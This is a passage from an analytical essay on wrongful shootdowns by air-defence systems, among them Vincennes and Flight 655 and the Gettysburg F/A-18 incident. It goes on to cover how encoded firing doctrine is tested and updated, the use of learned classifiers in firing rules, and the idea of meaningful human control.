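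The F/A-18 shootdown is a harder case because the system fired at what it had classified as a ballistic missile, so the failure was in the same function that protected the troops. The Air Force later decided that it would approve every shot itself. Hawley thought this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for approval. The restriction did no harm in 2003 only because no more ballistic missiles came.

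## Shootdowns in which the crew made the decision

Two incidents on US Navy cruisers suggest that people are less reliable at catching an automatic system's errors than the US Air Force presumably expected when it took over approval of every Patriot shot. The captains of USS Vincennes in 1988 and USS Gettysburg in 2024 each had data from Aegis and reports from a trained crew, and each decided to fire at aircraft that posed no threat.

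### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus climbing out of Bandar Abbas in Iran on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team compared the crew's testimony with the ship's Aegis tapes, which recorded the position, speed, altitude and IFF replies of every track, second by second. The tapes did not record what the captain and the two senior officers beside him had called up on their displays.

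Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off, and had entered Iranian waters during the fight. One of its guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to aim the other that books and equipment fell from the desks in the combat information centre. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civil airfield, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend.

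The important IFF replies were Mode III, which both civil and military aircraft use, and Mode II, which is military. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used Mode II code 1100. In the timeline below, times are in UTC and distances in nautical miles.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | A new track 47 miles away at 900 feet, replying only in Mode III | Several sailors believe they hear a report of F-14s |
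| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet at 40 miles | The ship begins radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still only Mode III | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II reply and a possible F-14, and a crew member adds an F-14 tag to the large screen |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away, and one officer suggests to the captain that it may be an airliner |
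| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | From about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator reports that the altitude is falling |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles | The captain turns the firing key at 06:54:05, and the missiles hit the airliner 38 seconds later, at 13,500 feet |

The crew's reports first differed from the tapes on the aircraft's identity. Aegis had an active IFF doctrine that challenged every air track at 5 miles or more once a minute. This encoded rule produced the right evidence, since the airliner answered only in Mode III. The misleading Mode II reply came from a separate challenge that the identification supervisor made by hand. His equipment picked up replies from a set distance, called the range gate, which did not move with the aircraft he had selected. He left it on the airfield for almost 90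 seconds. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, since the atmosphere was carrying radio signals unusually far that day. The tactical information coordinator challenged the airliner again and got only Mode III, but the airliner remained labelled an F-14.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. They were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, when the coordinator began to report a descent, although his console should have shown a steady climb. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the hearings had closed, suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. Fogarty also thought the coordinator might have read out the distance, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken it for altitude. Three other crew members supported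 the report of a descent, but it is unclear whether they reached that belief independently.

A mix-up over track numbers is another possibility. Vincennes had first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from a nearby frigate, USS Sides. A British warship soon used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and at 06:52 someone at a console on Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Several of the crew later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, but Aegis never recorded it above 390 before the launch. Fogarty found that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not rule out somebody reading data from the old number. The mix-up could explain the wrong speed, but it explains the descent less well, because the strike aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator looked.

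One sailor's memory of an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles did match the tapes, but the tapes recorded that altitude half a minute after the missiles hit, as the wreck was falling.

### What Aegis did not do

The crew fired the missiles, although some accounts claim that Aegis fired on its own. Only the captain and the tactical action officer had authority to release weapons, and the captain turned the key himself. The crew had trouble launching the missiles. The anti-air warfare coordinator repeatedly pressed the wrong buttons, and his console kept prompting him to select a weapon. The sailor in charge of the missile system asked him to confirm the order aloud. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode, but with a hold on firing, and the other was out of order.

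Under a standing order, the crews of US ships in the Gulf identified every track that originated in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 began with that label, which was then changed to F-14. Aegis had not labelled the aircraft civilian. The measurements on the tapes fitted an airliner but did not rule out a military aircraft, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil air routes. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

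Encoded doctrine had little to do with the label. One identification rule could mark tracks as assumed enemies, but only at speeds of 1,150 to 2,200 knots, and the airliner was flying at about a third of that minimum. The ship also had an alert rule for inbound aircraft at 15 to 30 miles. The airliner flew through that range, but Fogarty's report records that no target triggered an alert and does not explain why.

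The Navy had an interest in blaming its sailors rather than Aegis, its expensive new combat system. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes how Navy officers had worried for weeks about the reputation of Aegis before leaked findings shifted the blame to the crew. But Vincennes's tapes also contradicted the government's first account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said the aircraft was diving, travelling at over 500 miles an hour and outside its air corridor. Witnesses on Sides, using their own ship's equipment, remembered a climbing aircraft that replied in Mode III. The finding that Aegis recorded the flight correctly therefore does not depend on Vincennes's tapes alone.

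### Would the captain have fired anyway?

The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. Crowe doubted that this report alone settled the decision, because the aircraft had come from a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered the warnings. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought that the final report of a rapid, accelerating descent towards the ship may have been pivotal. Fogarty thought that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of tactical information.

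The captain's behaviour fits Crist's view somewhat better. He already believed the aircraft was an F-14 when it reached 20 miles, the distance at which his ship had announced it would fire, but he waited because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. It was still emitting none when he fired, but by then it was closer and, he believed, diving. The distance alone might have been enough to make him fire, though, because he expected his missiles to become less effective inside 10 miles.

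The aircraft's silence on the radio was much weaker evidence of hostility than it seemed. A briefing had told arriving crews that airliners would not answer on the military distress frequency, yet five of the nine warnings went out on it. The pilot was probably not listening to the international distress frequency either, because he was busy with the climb and talking to air traffic controllers. Vincennes could not easily ask those controllers about the aircraft, since each US ship in the Gulf had only one suitable radio, which was kept on the international distress frequency and could take an hour to retune.

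Recent experience also made a fighter seem likely. US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the month before the shootdown, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. But these figures covered only the aircraft that crews had found suspicious enough to challenge, while well over 1,000 civil flights crossed the region every week. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable, but Flight 655 was 27 minutes late.

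Two sailors on Sides, about 18 miles away, correctly judged that the aircraft was a civil flight. One of them said he had told the ship's tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their conclusion never reached the captain of Vincennes.

### Displays, teams and stress

The captain mostly looked at a large flat display that showed each track's position, course and identity label. It could not show changes in altitude. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, an officer had to find the right line on a small console readout and compare successive numbers. The "F-14" tag was on the large display, where everyone could see it. Crowe recommended adding an "ascending" or "descending" indicator to the large display, and a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty asked the Navy to investigate how to make the IFF range gate follow the selected aircraft.

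These changes would have made checking easier, but Crist wrote that the way the crew was organised had also in effect removed a double check. The captain had moved much of the air defence work from the anti-air warfare coordinator, who had not completed his formal qualification, to a more experienced officer beside him. The coordinator became little more than a console operator, while the experienced officer also had to talk to headquarters by radio about both the boats and the aircraft. That officer could have seen on the readout in front of him that the aircraft was climbing, but he accepted what his colleagues told him, and the captain, occupied with the boats, accepted it from him.

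The voice circuit was so busy that the crew had to switch between two channels. The captain had about 3 minutes 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. That was a short time, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only a minute. Checking the readout takes a few seconds, and the crew lacked a reason to doubt what they had heard more than they lacked the time to check.

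The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. *Making Decisions Under Stress* (Cannon-Bowers and Salas, 1998) collects much of the programme's work.

*Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments* (Kaempf, Klein and colleagues, 1996) found that experienced officers seldom compared several courses of action. They usually recognised a situation from familiar features and responded accordingly. If the features were confusing, they built a story to explain them. This works well when the story is right, but someone skilled at it can explain away almost any contrary fact. On Vincennes, the lack of radar signals might have suggested that the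 aircraft was not attacking, but the captain knew that an F-14 could approach with its radar off.

Other researchers in the programme therefore trained officers to assume that their assessment was wrong and to find another explanation for the same evidence. They also designed displays that listed the evidence for and against an assessment. Entin and Serfaty (1999), in *Adaptive Team Coordination*, trained naval teams to notice rising stress and to pass on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams did better in simulated engagements, although a simulation cannot reproduce the fear of being hit. With such training, a sailor who saw that the airliner was climbing might have said so more forcefully.

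Stress only partly explains the shootdown. A 1992 thesis in the Black Vault's online archive of declassified documents (on the page *Shootdown Iran Air Flight 655 July 3 1988*) noted how much research on the incident concentrated on stress, and examined organisational factors instead. The standing order to assume that every track from Iran was an enemy, for example, would have had the same effect on a calm crew. Crist said he would have the order corrected.

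### USS Gettysburg

The main problem on Gettysburg, 36 years later, was missing information. The cruiser ran air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which were fighting the Houthi movement from the Red Sea. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the Navy released its investigation on 4 December 2025. Parts of it remain blacked out.

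The carrier launched strikes on Yemen on 21 December 2024. Air Force Times reports that Link 16, the data link ships and aircraft use to share positions and tracks, then failed for about three hours. The Houthis replied with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to help shoot these down. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, who called his superiors to voice concern. The air wing's air defence plan had not reached every unit, and some radio messages from returning aircraft went unanswered.

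Several F/A-18 fighters were still returning to the carrier when people on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed. The crew tagged two of the fighters "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. At 11.25 p.m. UTC, early on 22 December local time, the ship fired at the first. The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn towards them, ejected before it hit, and survived. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at the second jet. Its pilot switched on the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire.

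TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes what had gone wrong with the equipment:

- **IFF:** the system, which should have identified the jets as friendly, was not working, and the sailors on watch did not know this.
- **Link 16:** it had performed badly for weeks, with repeated failures in the days and hours before the shootdown.
- **Ship's radar:** the crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
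- **Radar aircraft:** the E-2D that was watching the area from above also had radar problems.

The missing replies were dangerous because the crew did not know about the IFF fault. In the earlier invented example, where half of the aircraft were hostile, a silent track was about 95 per cent likely to be hostile, assuming the equipment worked. If the equipment has failed, every track is silent, so the probability stays at 50 per cent. A crew that believes every friendly aircraft has landed will put the probability close to 100 per cent whether or not the equipment works.

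According to Air Force Times, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. A lawyer on the strike group's staff had also noticed friendly symbols on what the crew had reported as a missile. But the battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, did not order the crew to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes. An order would have had to reach the missile operators within about a minute to stop them from firing on the second jet. TWZ reports that people on Gettysburg ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

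The crew had also had little practice with the ships and pilots it was protecting. Gettysburg had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only three days before and had spent just seven of the preceding 45 days with it. Janes quotes the Navy's finding that a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser contributed to the error, meaning that nobody pressed the captain hard enough to reconsider. Investigators called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent", although Fogarty had called the decision on Vincennes prudent. Gettysburg's captain had less evidence than Vincennes's that those particular aircraft were about to attack, and his crew could have learned of the equipment faults beforehand. The Navy later found similar IFF software problems on other ships and paid for repairs.

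### Flight 752 and the losses over Kuwait

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran's accident investigators reported in 2021 that the unit's crew had moved their equipment without properly realigning it to north. The directions on the display were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner that had just left the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator could not get a message through to his command centre and fired without the permission he needed. Iran's account calls for caution because it was explaining the conduct of its own forces, but the misalignment would explain how an operator who read his display correctly could make a serious error.

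The US lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Early accounts attributed the losses to ground-based air defences, but later reports blamed a Kuwaiti fighter pilot's error. No final official findings appear to be public. If the later reports are right, the case is further evidence that people make such mistakes, but not evidence about encoded doctrine.

### Where different rules would have helped

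Shootdowns are a biased sample of human decisions, because a crew that correctly holds its fire rarely prompts an inquiry. Fogarty's report mentions no shots fired at any of the aircraft that US ships challenged in the month before Flight 655. Human judgement therefore probably prevents some errors. It failed on Vincennes and Gettysburg because the person deciding had the same mistaken reports or gaps in information as everyone else.

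Different encoded doctrine, with narrower or broader conditions for calling a track hostile or firing at it, would have helped in some of these cases.

The crew of Vincennes misread correct data. A narrow doctrine statement could have helped because it would have used the recorded altitude instead of the spoken reports. For example, it could have alerted the captain whenever a track labelled as an attacking fighter was climbing inside a civil airway and replying only in Mode III. But a broad rule, such as one to fire at any "assumed enemy" that came within 10 miles, would also have destroyed the airliner.

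Even the narrow rule, exempting climbing aircraft in airways, would have given a suicide attacker a safe route. The Navy warned in its orders for the Gulf that such an attack was most likely to come from a craft behaving normally until the last moment. The rule would therefore have worked better as an alert than as an absolute ban on firing.

The operator who shot down Flight 752 appears to have trusted wrong data. Tighter limits on speed or direction would do little to prevent such an error, because a computer given the same misaligned bearings would have applied even a narrow rule to the wrong direction. A useful rule would have compared the data with another source, for instance by withholding a hostile label until the track matched one from a second radar. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado also trusted a wrong label, but tighter criteria could have prevented that error.

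Gettysburg's crew filled gaps in the data with what they expected to see. The most useful rule would have applied when IFF or Link 16 was unreliable. It would have stopped the software from treating silence as evidence and alerted the crew before anyone labeled a silent track hostile. The software would have had to detect the fault, which may have been difficult because the failures were intermittent. A minimum target speed might also have excluded a jet that had slowed to land, but not if the crew had lowered the minimum to cover the Houthis' slow drones.

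Looser firing rules would not have prevented any of these shootdowns and might have caused more, but they could have helped the frigate USS Stark. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not fired at the aircraft, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Fogarty listed the memory of Stark among the reasons the captain decided to fire at Flight 655.

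## Testing and changing encoded doctrine

A rule that would have prevented one of these shootdowns could cause another in different traffic, so a navy has to test its rules before a crew switches them on. It can do some of this testing without a ship or a missile, because a written rule is precise enough for a computer to check.

### Conflicts and gaps

Two rules conflict if the same track can meet the conditions of both and they require incompatible actions. In an invented example, one rule labels any track above 2,000 metres in a civil airway "assumed friend", and another labels any closing track faster than 250 metres a second "hostile". An airliner with a strong tailwind could meet both. The designers must decide which rule takes priority. If the system keeps the most recent label, the airliner's label could depend on the order in which the rules run.

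A gap is a case that no rule covers. If one rule applies below 1,000 metres and another above, neither covers an aircraft at exactly 1,000 metres. Missing data cause more trouble. A new track may have no altitude yet, and software that stores a missing altitude as zero would treat it as skimming the sea.

A computer can search for both faults exhaustively, because the rules treat all values between the same limits alike. Suppose the rules use four measurements with three limits each. Each measurement then falls into one of four ranges or is missing, which gives 5⁴, or 625, combinations. Three IFF states (friendly reply, no reply, not challenged) and six identity labels raise this to 11,250. If the crew can switch each of ten doctrine statements on or off, there are about 11.5 million cases, which an ordinary computer can check quickly.

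Such a search can prove that no two active rules conflict, but it can't show that 1,000 metres is the right limit. Unless the program also checks sequences of events, it misses errors that develop over time, such as a hostile label that stays on a track after the reason for it has gone. The Navy appears to have published little about whether it checks Aegis doctrine in this way.

Testers can also run the old and new rules on recorded traffic and compare the results. Replaying a day's tracks near the oil platforms in the earlier example would have shown that the lower speed limit classed 25 civil helicopters as targets. But a recording includes only what flew past that day, and the recorded pilots cannot respond to a warning issued during the replay.

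### Simulation and live trials

A simulation can add raids, equipment faults and pilots who change course. Before testers rely on one, they need to check that the software does what its designers intended and that its results match real data closely enough. An official then accredits it, which means accepting it for a particular use.

Live trials supply the real data, but they are few and often go wrong. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) assesses weapons independently of the services that buy them. According to its report for fiscal year 2018, range safety limits how much testers can learn about self-defence on a crewed ship. In one trial that year, targets imitating anti-ship missiles approached the cruiser Mobile Bay in a very different pattern from the planned one. The ship intercepted them all, but the trial did not meet its objectives. The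 Navy planned another trial with small boats, missiles and a drone, but had to reduce it to a shot at a drone.

In March 2024, the destroyer Jack H. Lucas, the first with the newer Baseline 10 version of Aegis, took part in a ballistic missile test using a simulated interceptor. According to the 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, problems with the radar and with Aegis prevented the testers from collecting much of the data they wanted on Baseline 10. The test did expose those problems, which a simulation with a perfect radar would not have revealed.

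### The test office's latest findings

The newest edition, part of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), came out in March. Its Aegis chapter says DOT&E had too little data to determine the combat effectiveness of Baseline 10.0 or the Baseline 9 variants still in testing. DOT&E has assessed the effectiveness of one variant, Capability Package 22-1, but the result is classified. Publicly, it judged that variant "not currently operationally suitable" because of low reliability and concerns about availability. Tests also continued to show unstable software and unreliable hardware in the Aegis display system and the older SPY-1 radar. The display problems affect human control because an officer cannot veto an engagement that does not appear on a frozen screen.

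The lack of data does not show that Aegis works badly, and Aegis ships have shot down many missiles and drones in the Red Sea. The findings also do not cover individual doctrine statements, which a crew could write badly even on a reliable system.

Testing is well behind schedule. DOT&E's 2023 report expected testing of the current Baseline 9 series to end in early fiscal year 2025, but the office now expects it to end in 2027. The delay may be partly because the Navy keeps adding variants. Simulation has also been delayed. In 2018 the office expected a test bed for combined air and missile defence by 2020. It now expects the Navy to accredit the Combat System Test Bed for Baseline 10.0 in fiscal year 2028. The two test beds may not be the same software, but testers have needed an accredited model throughout that time.

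Meanwhile, the office has lost most of its staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30, starting in May 2025. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the cuts limit the depth and breadth of the office's oversight. GAO (2026) also found that halting a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

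### Why a good test score can mislead

Test scores depend on the mix of traffic, just as the meaning of a silent IFF does. Suppose that a classifier catches 99 per cent of hostile tracks and mislabels 1 per cent of the others, and that 2 of 1,000 tracks are hostile. These numbers are invented. The proportion of its hostile labels that are right is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 998) ≈ 0.17.

The same classifier looks very different in other traffic:

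| Hostile tracks per 1,000 | Correct hostile labels | Wrong hostile labels | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.98 | 9.98 | 17% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 99% |

If half the objects in a trial are targets, the developer can accurately report that 99 per cent of the system's hostile labels were correct. On a quiet patrol, where only about 1 object in 500 is a target, about five in six of the same system's hostile labels would be wrong. To make 90 per cent of them correct on that patrol, the developer would have to cut the share of non-targets labelled hostile from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,500.

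A second check with the same accuracy would raise the share from 17 to 95 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's. The errors of the two Patriot batteries near Karbala may not have been independent.

### How many trials a rare error needs

Testing for rare errors takes far more trials than any navy can carry out at sea. Suppose a navy wants to show that wrongful engagements occur in fewer than 1 of 10,000 cases. If the true rate is p, the probability of n independent trials without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability must be no more than 5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000, so

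n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 30,000.

If one error occurs, the number of trials required rises to about 47,000. At 20 live trials a year, an invented but generous figure, even 30,000 would take 1,500 years. A simulation running one case a minute would complete 30,000 in about three weeks.

The simulated cases must be independent and resemble the conditions in which crews will use the system. Repeating one raid 30,000 times adds little information. If the simulated IFF never fails, none of the runs will test the kind of IFF failure that occurred on Gettysburg.

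Written rules somewhat reduce the testing burden, because testers can check the rules' logic by exhaustive search and use trials for sensors, data links and people. Strictly speaking, however, a software update creates a different system, so the count of trials starts again. Testers can reuse earlier results only if they can show that the update does not affect those results.

### Updates during combat

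The Navy changed Aegis repeatedly while its ships were under fire in the Red Sea, much faster than anyone could have run live trials on this scale. Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024) describes the process. After the destroyer Carney shot down three cruise missiles in October 2023, the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center, which develops tactics for surface ships, set up a round-the-clock watch to support the crews. Ships sent in their accounts of each engagement with radar and combat-system data, which Navy specialists, Lockheed Martin and the Johns Hopkins laboratory used to look for improvements.

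Some of these improvements needed no new code. The centre's commander, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, gave the example of setting systems to focus on speeds typical of Houthi weapons. He was talking mainly about radar, but a crew that adjusted a firing rule in the same way would face the problem of the slow helicopters. Others were software changes, which the Abraham Lincoln strike group tried in training before the Navy sent them to ships in the Middle East. Marks said these changes had greatly increased capability but would not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they affected encoded doctrine.

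Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025) reports that naval forces used this feedback process 55 times in 15 months, about once every eight days. That count includes changes in tactics as well as software. In a sponsored article, Lockheed Martin (2025) claimed that crews had installed Aegis updates themselves in the Red Sea and that one update went from request to certification in days. The company was promoting its own product, but Marks also said that small updates had reached deployed ships. WHRO's *Programmers at Dam Neck aid Norfolk-based ships in the Red Sea* describes similar work on Phalanx by programmers in Virginia who were in daily contact with the crews.

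The practice continued in the 2026 war on Iran. In Taylor (2026), *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who heads the Navy's programme office for combat systems, says it delivered a new counter-drone capability to ships already at sea. He credits automated testing and virtualised systems for the speed of delivery, and maintains that the Navy did not lower its safety standards.

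One way to test a change is to run it on a virtual copy of Aegis aboard the ship. In 2021, a Navy officer quoted by the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defence, described how an update could run on the copy in the background while the crew kept using the existing software. If the copy receives the same sensor data, testers can see where the new version would have acted differently without letting it fire. In a quiet week, they would learn whether it mistakes ordinary aircraft for threats, but very little about how it would respond to a raid.

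### The IFF fault across the fleet

This process had been running for more than a year when Gettysburg shot down the F/A-18. Its lessons came from engagements, which may have made it easy to overlook IFF faults that did not lead to one, such as a friendly jet disappearing from the IFF display and then landing safely.

Sailors on Gettysburg told investigators that the system intermittently displayed out-of-date IFF information, failed to show replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted form of IFF, and did not match IFF data with tracks from the network ships use to share radar measurements, according to TWZ. A test of the IFF equipment alone could miss the last fault, because it might appear only when the crew connected the systems.

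Senior officers told reporters in December 2025 that the interoperability fault affected ships "across the board", not just cruisers. One officer said the software repairs were still under way, so some ships may not have had a corrected version. The Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis, including some outside IFF. It had also started 15 training initiatives.

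U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion as causes but leaves out the software. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators also found the strike group had done little to address the repeated IFF failures. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted that he had not properly assessed the combined risk of the group's equipment and training level. A ship that passes every check before sailing can still become unsafe to operate under the same rules a few weeks later.

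### Who approves a change and who hears about it

The Navy has a formal process for certifying software. According to a 2019 U.S. Navy budget document, carriers, amphibious ships and surface combatants need an interoperability assessment before certification, and the Naval Sea Systems Command has central responsibility for interoperability. Dickinson's account suggests that his office judges whether an update is ready for a deployed ship. It is unclear how much of the full certification the Navy repeats for a small update, or whether anyone ashore must approve a limit that a crew changes in its own doctrine.

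An update to Aegis can change what a doctrine statement does even if nobody edits the statement. In a hypothetical case, a rule applies above 100 metres a second, and an update changes how Aegis smooths its measurements. A friendly jet that used to appear at 98 metres a second now appears at 102 and meets the rule. Whoever approves the update should therefore replay the doctrine that ships are using and tell the ships' crews about any difference.

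Marks listed several ways crews learn of changes, including direct advice, weekly meetings, briefings before deployment and advanced training exercises. The Navy also produces guides to the capabilities and limitations of a strike group's systems. Most of these methods suit a crew that has not yet sailed, so a crew that installs an update at sea may have to learn its effects on watch. Time can be short even before deployment. An official in Gettysburg's strike group complained to investigators that its joint exercise was too brief to find out what didn't work and try something else.

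Crews may also have too little influence on what gets tested. In a January 2026 report on ship testing, GAO found that Navy policy does not ensure that organisations representing the fleet consistently take part in planning the tests.

Updates may soon arrive on a fixed schedule. According to *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin* (Taylor, 2026), Lockheed Martin delivered the first version of a common combat system for surface ships in May 2026, to begin a planned six-month cycle of updates and certifications. Delivery to the Navy comes before installation across the fleet. If each update needed 30,000 new trials, testers would need to run about 164 a day, which is possible only in simulation.

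### When a learned classifier supplies the identity

All of these checks become harder if a written rule relies on a learned classifier to identify targets. For example, a rule might have the system fire at any track within 30 kilometres that is labelled hostile. An officer can read the whole rule, but if a neural network assigns the label, the criteria for "hostile" are contained in a very large set of numerical weights that no officer can usefully read. An exhaustive search can still show how the rule treats each label, but not which aircraft will receive it.

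Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, stresses this difference in an April 2026 proposal to Congress. Engineers can in principle trace how Aegis or Patriot reached a result, but a learned system can fail without warning on data unlike its training examples. The group cites Project Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing imagery, whose early training data came from the Middle East and which worked poorly in Ukraine until developers added images from there. An enemy can also look for small changes to an object that make a learned system misclassify it.

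Retraining can also change which targets a rule covers without changing the rule's text. If a rule requires a hostility score above 0.9, an aircraft that scored 0.87 before retraining could score 0.93 afterward and meet the requirement.

Readable code has limits. Patriot's engineers could read its classification rules, but the Army still sent it to war with known misclassification problems. A learned classifier might also be better at telling a drone from a bird than any set of speed and altitude limits. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that critics should specify which system they mean, because an objection to one kind often does not apply to another. They describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir intelligence product in which learned models interpret sensor data and, according to the company, user-written rules trigger notifications. In a weapon, the same arrangement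 could destroy an aircraft by mistake instead of wasting an analyst's time with a false notification.

One safeguard is to keep the measured conditions in the firing rule and use the classifier only to rule out targets. The system could then engage a track only if it was low, fast and close, and the classifier also labeled it hostile. A classifier error could still let a real missile through, but it could not cause the system to engage an aircraft outside the written limits.

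There is little public evidence that such classifiers already supply identities to firing rules. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports on a September 2026 request for proposals, which shows what the Pentagon wants to buy rather than what it has. The Vanguard USA's *USS Pinckney begins first SPY-6(V)4 destroyer radar refit* (2026) mentions in one sentence that the Navy recently "moved to field" AI target recognition software on five destroyers, but this does not establish that the software is in use or that any weapon acts on its output.

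### Certification before purchase

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require certification of military AI before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to demonstrate robustness and explainability, among other things, and supply a model card. The card would list the training data and its gaps, the conditions in which performance falls, known failures, and uses for which the system is not certified. The group also proposes a five-second minimum decision time that would exempt time-critical defences, but it does not propose exempting them from certification.

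Checking early is useful because a buyer has most influence before signing, and because training cannot easily make up for a poor design, as the Army found with Patriot. Finding problems late also causes delays. In December 2025, GAO reported that defence programmes had named problems found during testing as a contributor to theirs. But certification aimed only at AI might miss older systems, even though Patriot's misclassifications and the Aegis IFF fault were the kind of failure that a model card ought to disclose.

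The harm from delaying an update depends on whether the ships come under attack. Suppose an update raises the chance of stopping each missile from 90 to 95 per cent. If the ships face 40 missiles over the next six months, waiting that long would let through two more on average. If they face none, waiting would not lead to any missed interceptions. Whoever decides whether to wait would have to weigh the two extra missiles against the chance that the untested update causes a wrongful engagement, which testers do not know.

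A single certificate would go out of date quickly if updates came every six months or a developer retrained the classifier. The Pentagon could instead approve a set of automated tests before purchase and repeat them for each update. In an emergency, it could release a new rule that at first only alerts the crew, then allow automatic firing after more testing. That would preserve much of the speed that the Navy achieved in the Red Sea.

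Either arrangement needs enough independent testers. Military Times reported that in February 2026 the test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and that the office's staff feared the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. Unless Congress also paid for more testers, a certification rule would probably create a long queue of systems awaiting assessment or leave manufacturers to assess their own.

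## Meaningful human control and whether advance programming can provide it

Tests can show that a firing rule works as intended, but not whether writing the rule gave people control over the shots that follow, because that depends on what counts as control. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the standard is usually called meaningful human control, and it requires people to keep substantive, not merely formal, control over the use of force.

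### Where the phrase came from

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. A government spokesperson had promised that year that the operation of British weapons would "always be under human control". The promise was hard to test, since even someone who switches on a weapon and walks away has, in one sense, controlled it. Article 36 asked for meaningful control over individual attacks.

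Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, later wrote that the group had proposed the concept to open "a space for discussion and negotiation". Bode and Watts credit the concept with moving the UN talks past a deadlock over how to define autonomy. But because the phrase was loose, governments could endorse it while disagreeing about what it required.

Even the meaning of "attack" is open to dispute. If each missile launch is an attack, someone has to control every launch. But if an attack covers everything a ship fires at during one raid, a captain might meet the standard of meaningful human control with a single decision to activate a rule.

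### What the main accounts require

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from two claims that they expect most people to accept. It is unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button on a computer's prompt "without cognitive clarity or awareness" does not supply that control. They then list four elements:

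- predictable, reliable and transparent technology;
- accurate information for the user on the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use;
- timely human judgement and action, and the potential for timely intervention;
- accountability to a certain standard.

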